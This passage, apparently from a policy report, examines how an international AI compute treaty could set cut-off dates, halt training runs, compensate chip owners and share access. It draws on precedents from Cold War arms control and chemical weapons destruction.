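The two sides settled in June 1991. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet Union agreed to count the weapons in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces towards its limits, and to eliminate an equal number: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the number it had moved, by the end of 1995. These included 6,000 tanks. Other countries could not inspect this work, but the Soviet Union promised to leave enough visible evidence for them to confirm it by satellite.

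Russia inherited the pledge and missed the deadline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a Russian general blamed the expense and said weather and neglect had already ruined the equipment. The parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, but Russia did not finish with the tanks until June 2003.

The same tactics would work better with AI chips. A tank beyond the Urals has to travel back by rail before it can threaten Germany, but the owner of a cluster in a country outside the agreement can use it over the internet to train a model. Relabelling would also be easy, because the CFE treaty exempted weapons used only for research and development, and under a similar exemption an AI company could put most of its chips in that category. It would be safer to follow the 1991 settlement, which counted every weapon of a listed type, whichever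 force held it, unless the text made an exception.

Some critics wanted Bush to be tougher. Kosminsky, in *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, urged him not to sign without a binding commitment to destroy the transferred equipment. Bush signed and then withheld ratification, which recovered part of the loss. He could do this because the treaty wasn't yet in force and the Soviet Union still wanted it.

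### Choosing the date

An agreement could use any of four dates:

| Cut-off date | Time to rush | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into force | The negotiations, plus months or years for ratification | Rewards the longest rush |
| Signature | The negotiations | Parties can see the date coming |
| Announcement of talks | Little, if the announcement is a surprise | The talks may drag on or fail |
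| A date already past | None | Catches chips and models that people are already using |

The MIRI draft uses entry into force as the cut-off date. The CFE Treaty entered into force 20 months after it was signed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow about fifteenfold in 20 months.

Using the date of signature as the cut-off would shorten the rush but might not prevent it, since the Soviet Union moved its tanks before it signed. Once a state has signed, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before entry into force. A government that signed a limit on training and then hurried to complete a very large training run would arguably breach that duty. But the duty is vague, and there would be no inspectors yet.

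Governments often make tax changes effective from the day they announce them, so that people can't rearrange their affairs first. American and Chinese leaders could likewise make the cut-off date for AI the day they announce their plans, if they kept those plans secret until then. But the longer the talks lasted, the more people would come to rely on models trained after that date.

A cut-off date in the past prevents any rush to beat it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used one, and so did the Chemical Weapons Convention in its exemption for weapons dumped at sea. But few people needed what those dates excluded. With AI, a date one year before entry into force would exclude more than 60% of the world's computing capacity at recent growth rates, along with most of the best models. Negotiators would also argue over the date because they would know exactly whose models each option excluded.

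The announcement date looks like the best cut-off for models, because anyone who finished one later would have known the risk. Owners could seal these later models rather than delete them. For chips, the parties could declare everything they had at entry into force, however new. They could then calculate allowances and compensation from what they had on the announcement date, so stockpiling after it would gain them very little.

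### Training runs in progress

Under the MIRI draft, a party that discovers a training run above the limit has to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The developer would still have the weights produced before the halt.

The more warning a developer has of a halt, the less it loses. Developers usually adjust the weights in large steps at first and much smaller ones towards the end, which improves the finished model. A run that stops unexpectedly 60% of the way through therefore tends to produce a worse model than a shorter run that finishes as planned. With six months' notice, a developer would schedule its run to end the day before the cut-off.

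Letting unfinished runs continue would be worse, because a developer could start an enormous run on the last day and keep it going for years. An agreement could exempt only nearly complete runs, but inspectors would have to judge how complete a run was from logs the developer wrote before they arrived.

Governments could afford to reimburse developers for wasted computing. At the draft's assumed speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours, or around $56 million at $2 an hour. A developer would also lose the sales it had expected from the new model, a much larger sum, though its competitors would be under the same limit.

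### Freezes and early data

The parties could agree to an interim freeze on the day they announce talks, but a freeze can itself cause a rush if governments announce it too early. In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. But the United States had announced the date of its suspension more than two months ahead, and it carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks before that date.

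An AI freeze could forbid training runs larger than any already completed, as well as exports of AI chips to countries outside the talks. The United States could enforce the export ban through its existing licences. The training limit would be harder to check without inspectors, although runs of that size need large sites that intelligence agencies probably already watch. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought that negotiating faster would have been the only practical way to limit the Soviet transfers, but a freeze would make slow AI negotiations less harmful.

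Governments could also exchange data years before they sign an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for chemical weapons under a 1989 memorandum, and in 1990 they agreed to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. IDSA's *Russia & Chemical Weapons Destruction* credits the 1990 agreement with helping to settle the two countries' differences over verification before the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*, experience with the two documents partly informed how states now declare their chemical weapons.

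Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path for AI. Well before any binding limits, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of their data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. If chips later moved abroad or disappeared from the reports, the other side could ask about it while the records were fresh. Early reports would be less useful for finding sites kept secret from the start, because a government could keep leaving them out.

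### What the chips are worth

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.25 trillion. That is probably too high, because newer chips provide the same computing capacity for less. If they cost half as much per H100-equivalent, the total would be around $600 billion. Neither figure includes buildings or power supplies. The existing chips would sell for less than they cost to replace, because chips lose value quickly as they age.

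About 72% of this hardware is in the United States, so buying all of it would cost the US government roughly $450 billion to $900 billion. The top of that range is close to a year of American defence spending. Most of the money would go to a few of the world's richest companies, which would be hard to justify to taxpayers.

### When the US government has to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention it as one legal basis for bringing chips into monitored facilities. How much the government would owe depends on what it does with the chips.

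If the US government seized the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay their market value. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause protects movable property as well as land, in a case about raisins that growers had to hand over to the government. When courts set the payment, they generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, so the government couldn't ban most uses of a chip and then buy it for the price of scrap.

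If the government only restricted how owners used their chips, it would probably owe much less, or nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders had lawfully obtained objects made with eagle feathers before a law banned selling them. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep and display the objects. A company that could no longer use its chips for large training runs, but could still sell inference, would have a similarly weak claim.

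It is harder to predict whether the government would have to pay for chips it ordered destroyed. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees. The government could argue that large clusters are a comparable danger, but a court might not accept that argument for a chip that serves chatbot users. Model weights are probably trade secrets, which the Court has treated as property since 1984, but compensation for a frontier model would be hard to set because it has no market price.

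Inspectors' access could lead to claims too. In 2021 the Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. It also said the government can generally make inspections a condition of a permit, so a licence to operate AI chips would be the safer way to let inspectors in.

### Paying small owners

Compensating small owners would cost much less. Scher and colleagues propose encouraging owners to declare their chips through purchases and electricity subsidies. They would also let owners keep control of chips stored in a monitored facility. They expect such schemes to be most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100s. If small owners held 2% of the stock, or 800,000 H100-equivalents, buying all of those chips would cost about $12 billion to $25 billion.

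Owners would hide their chips or sell them abroad if the government paid too little for them. Too high a price would lead dealers to buy chips just to sell them to the government. The government could prevent this by paying only for chips that the seller already owned when the talks were announced. Lowering the price every month would reward owners for coming forward early.

### Who paid to destroy chemical weapons

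Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pay to destroy its own weapons. Unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, the party also pays for international inspectors to verify the weapons' storage and destruction.

Destroying its chemical weapons stockpile was very expensive for the United States. In January 1995 Congress's auditors, GAO (1995), reported that the official estimate of $11 billion was already too low. The final cost was around $40 billion, according to an outside expert's estimate in Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023), or $42 billion, according to a *New York Times* figure cited by Task & Purpose.

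About a third of the money spent destroying US chemical weapons went on the last tenth of them. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction* put the cost of destroying that tenth at just over $13.5 billion, plus $2 billion to $3 billion to clean and close the plants. Congress had required alternatives to incineration at the last two sites.

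Russia destroyed a larger stockpile than the United States for much less money, spending more than $5 billion according to its state media. The United States also destroyed its weapons more slowly, partly because more of them contained explosives and were harder to take apart, whereas Russia stored its chemicals in large tanks (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*).

Other countries also paid a good part of Russia's costs, despite the rule in Article IV. GAO found that by 2003 foreign donors had committed about $585 million, while Russia had spent about $95 million and destroyed 1.1% of its stockpile. Congress authorised more than $1 billion for a single plant at Shchuch'ye, which was meant to destroy about 14% of Russia's weapons, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006). The donors had a selfish reason to help, since thieves might have stolen the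 weapons before Russia found the money to destroy them.

Making owners pay for destruction seems fair for AI chips, because most of the owners are rich and shredding chips is cheap. Owners would lose more from no longer having the chips to use, and no treaty body could afford to compensate them for that. Inspections would also cost money. Under the MIRI draft, Executive Council members fund the coalition's regular budget, so the United States and China would pay at first.

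### What countries with few chips would want

A country with few chips and no frontier developer would accept a permanent disadvantage by joining, and a rush before the cut-off date would make that disadvantage worse. The country would probably ask for a share of the benefits in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse to join.

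The leading countries could provide access using only a small share of their chips. One per cent of the AI chips in the United States would be about 290,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used roughly three times as many in 2025 to serve around a billion people, so this 1% could provide a similar service to more than 300 million. The receiving countries would also need internet connections, models that work in their languages and people who know how to use them.

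Countries that rely on access to chips abroad might reasonably doubt that it would last. An American company can cut off a foreign customer in seconds, and a government could order it to during a trade dispute. Many countries would therefore want some chips on their own soil, even though chips spread across more countries are harder to monitor. They would also want a say in decisions about training limits and an end date for the exemption for existing models.

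The CFE treaty suggests a way to supply the chips. The United States planned to give its surplus weapons to NATO allies that had room under their own limits, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected that the country wouldn't have to destroy any. Under an AI agreement with a cap for each country, a party above its cap could hand over working chips to parties below theirs, with inspectors following the chips to their new sites. China would object if the United States gave all of its surplus to close allies, so negotiators would probably have to reserve a share for countries aligned with neither.
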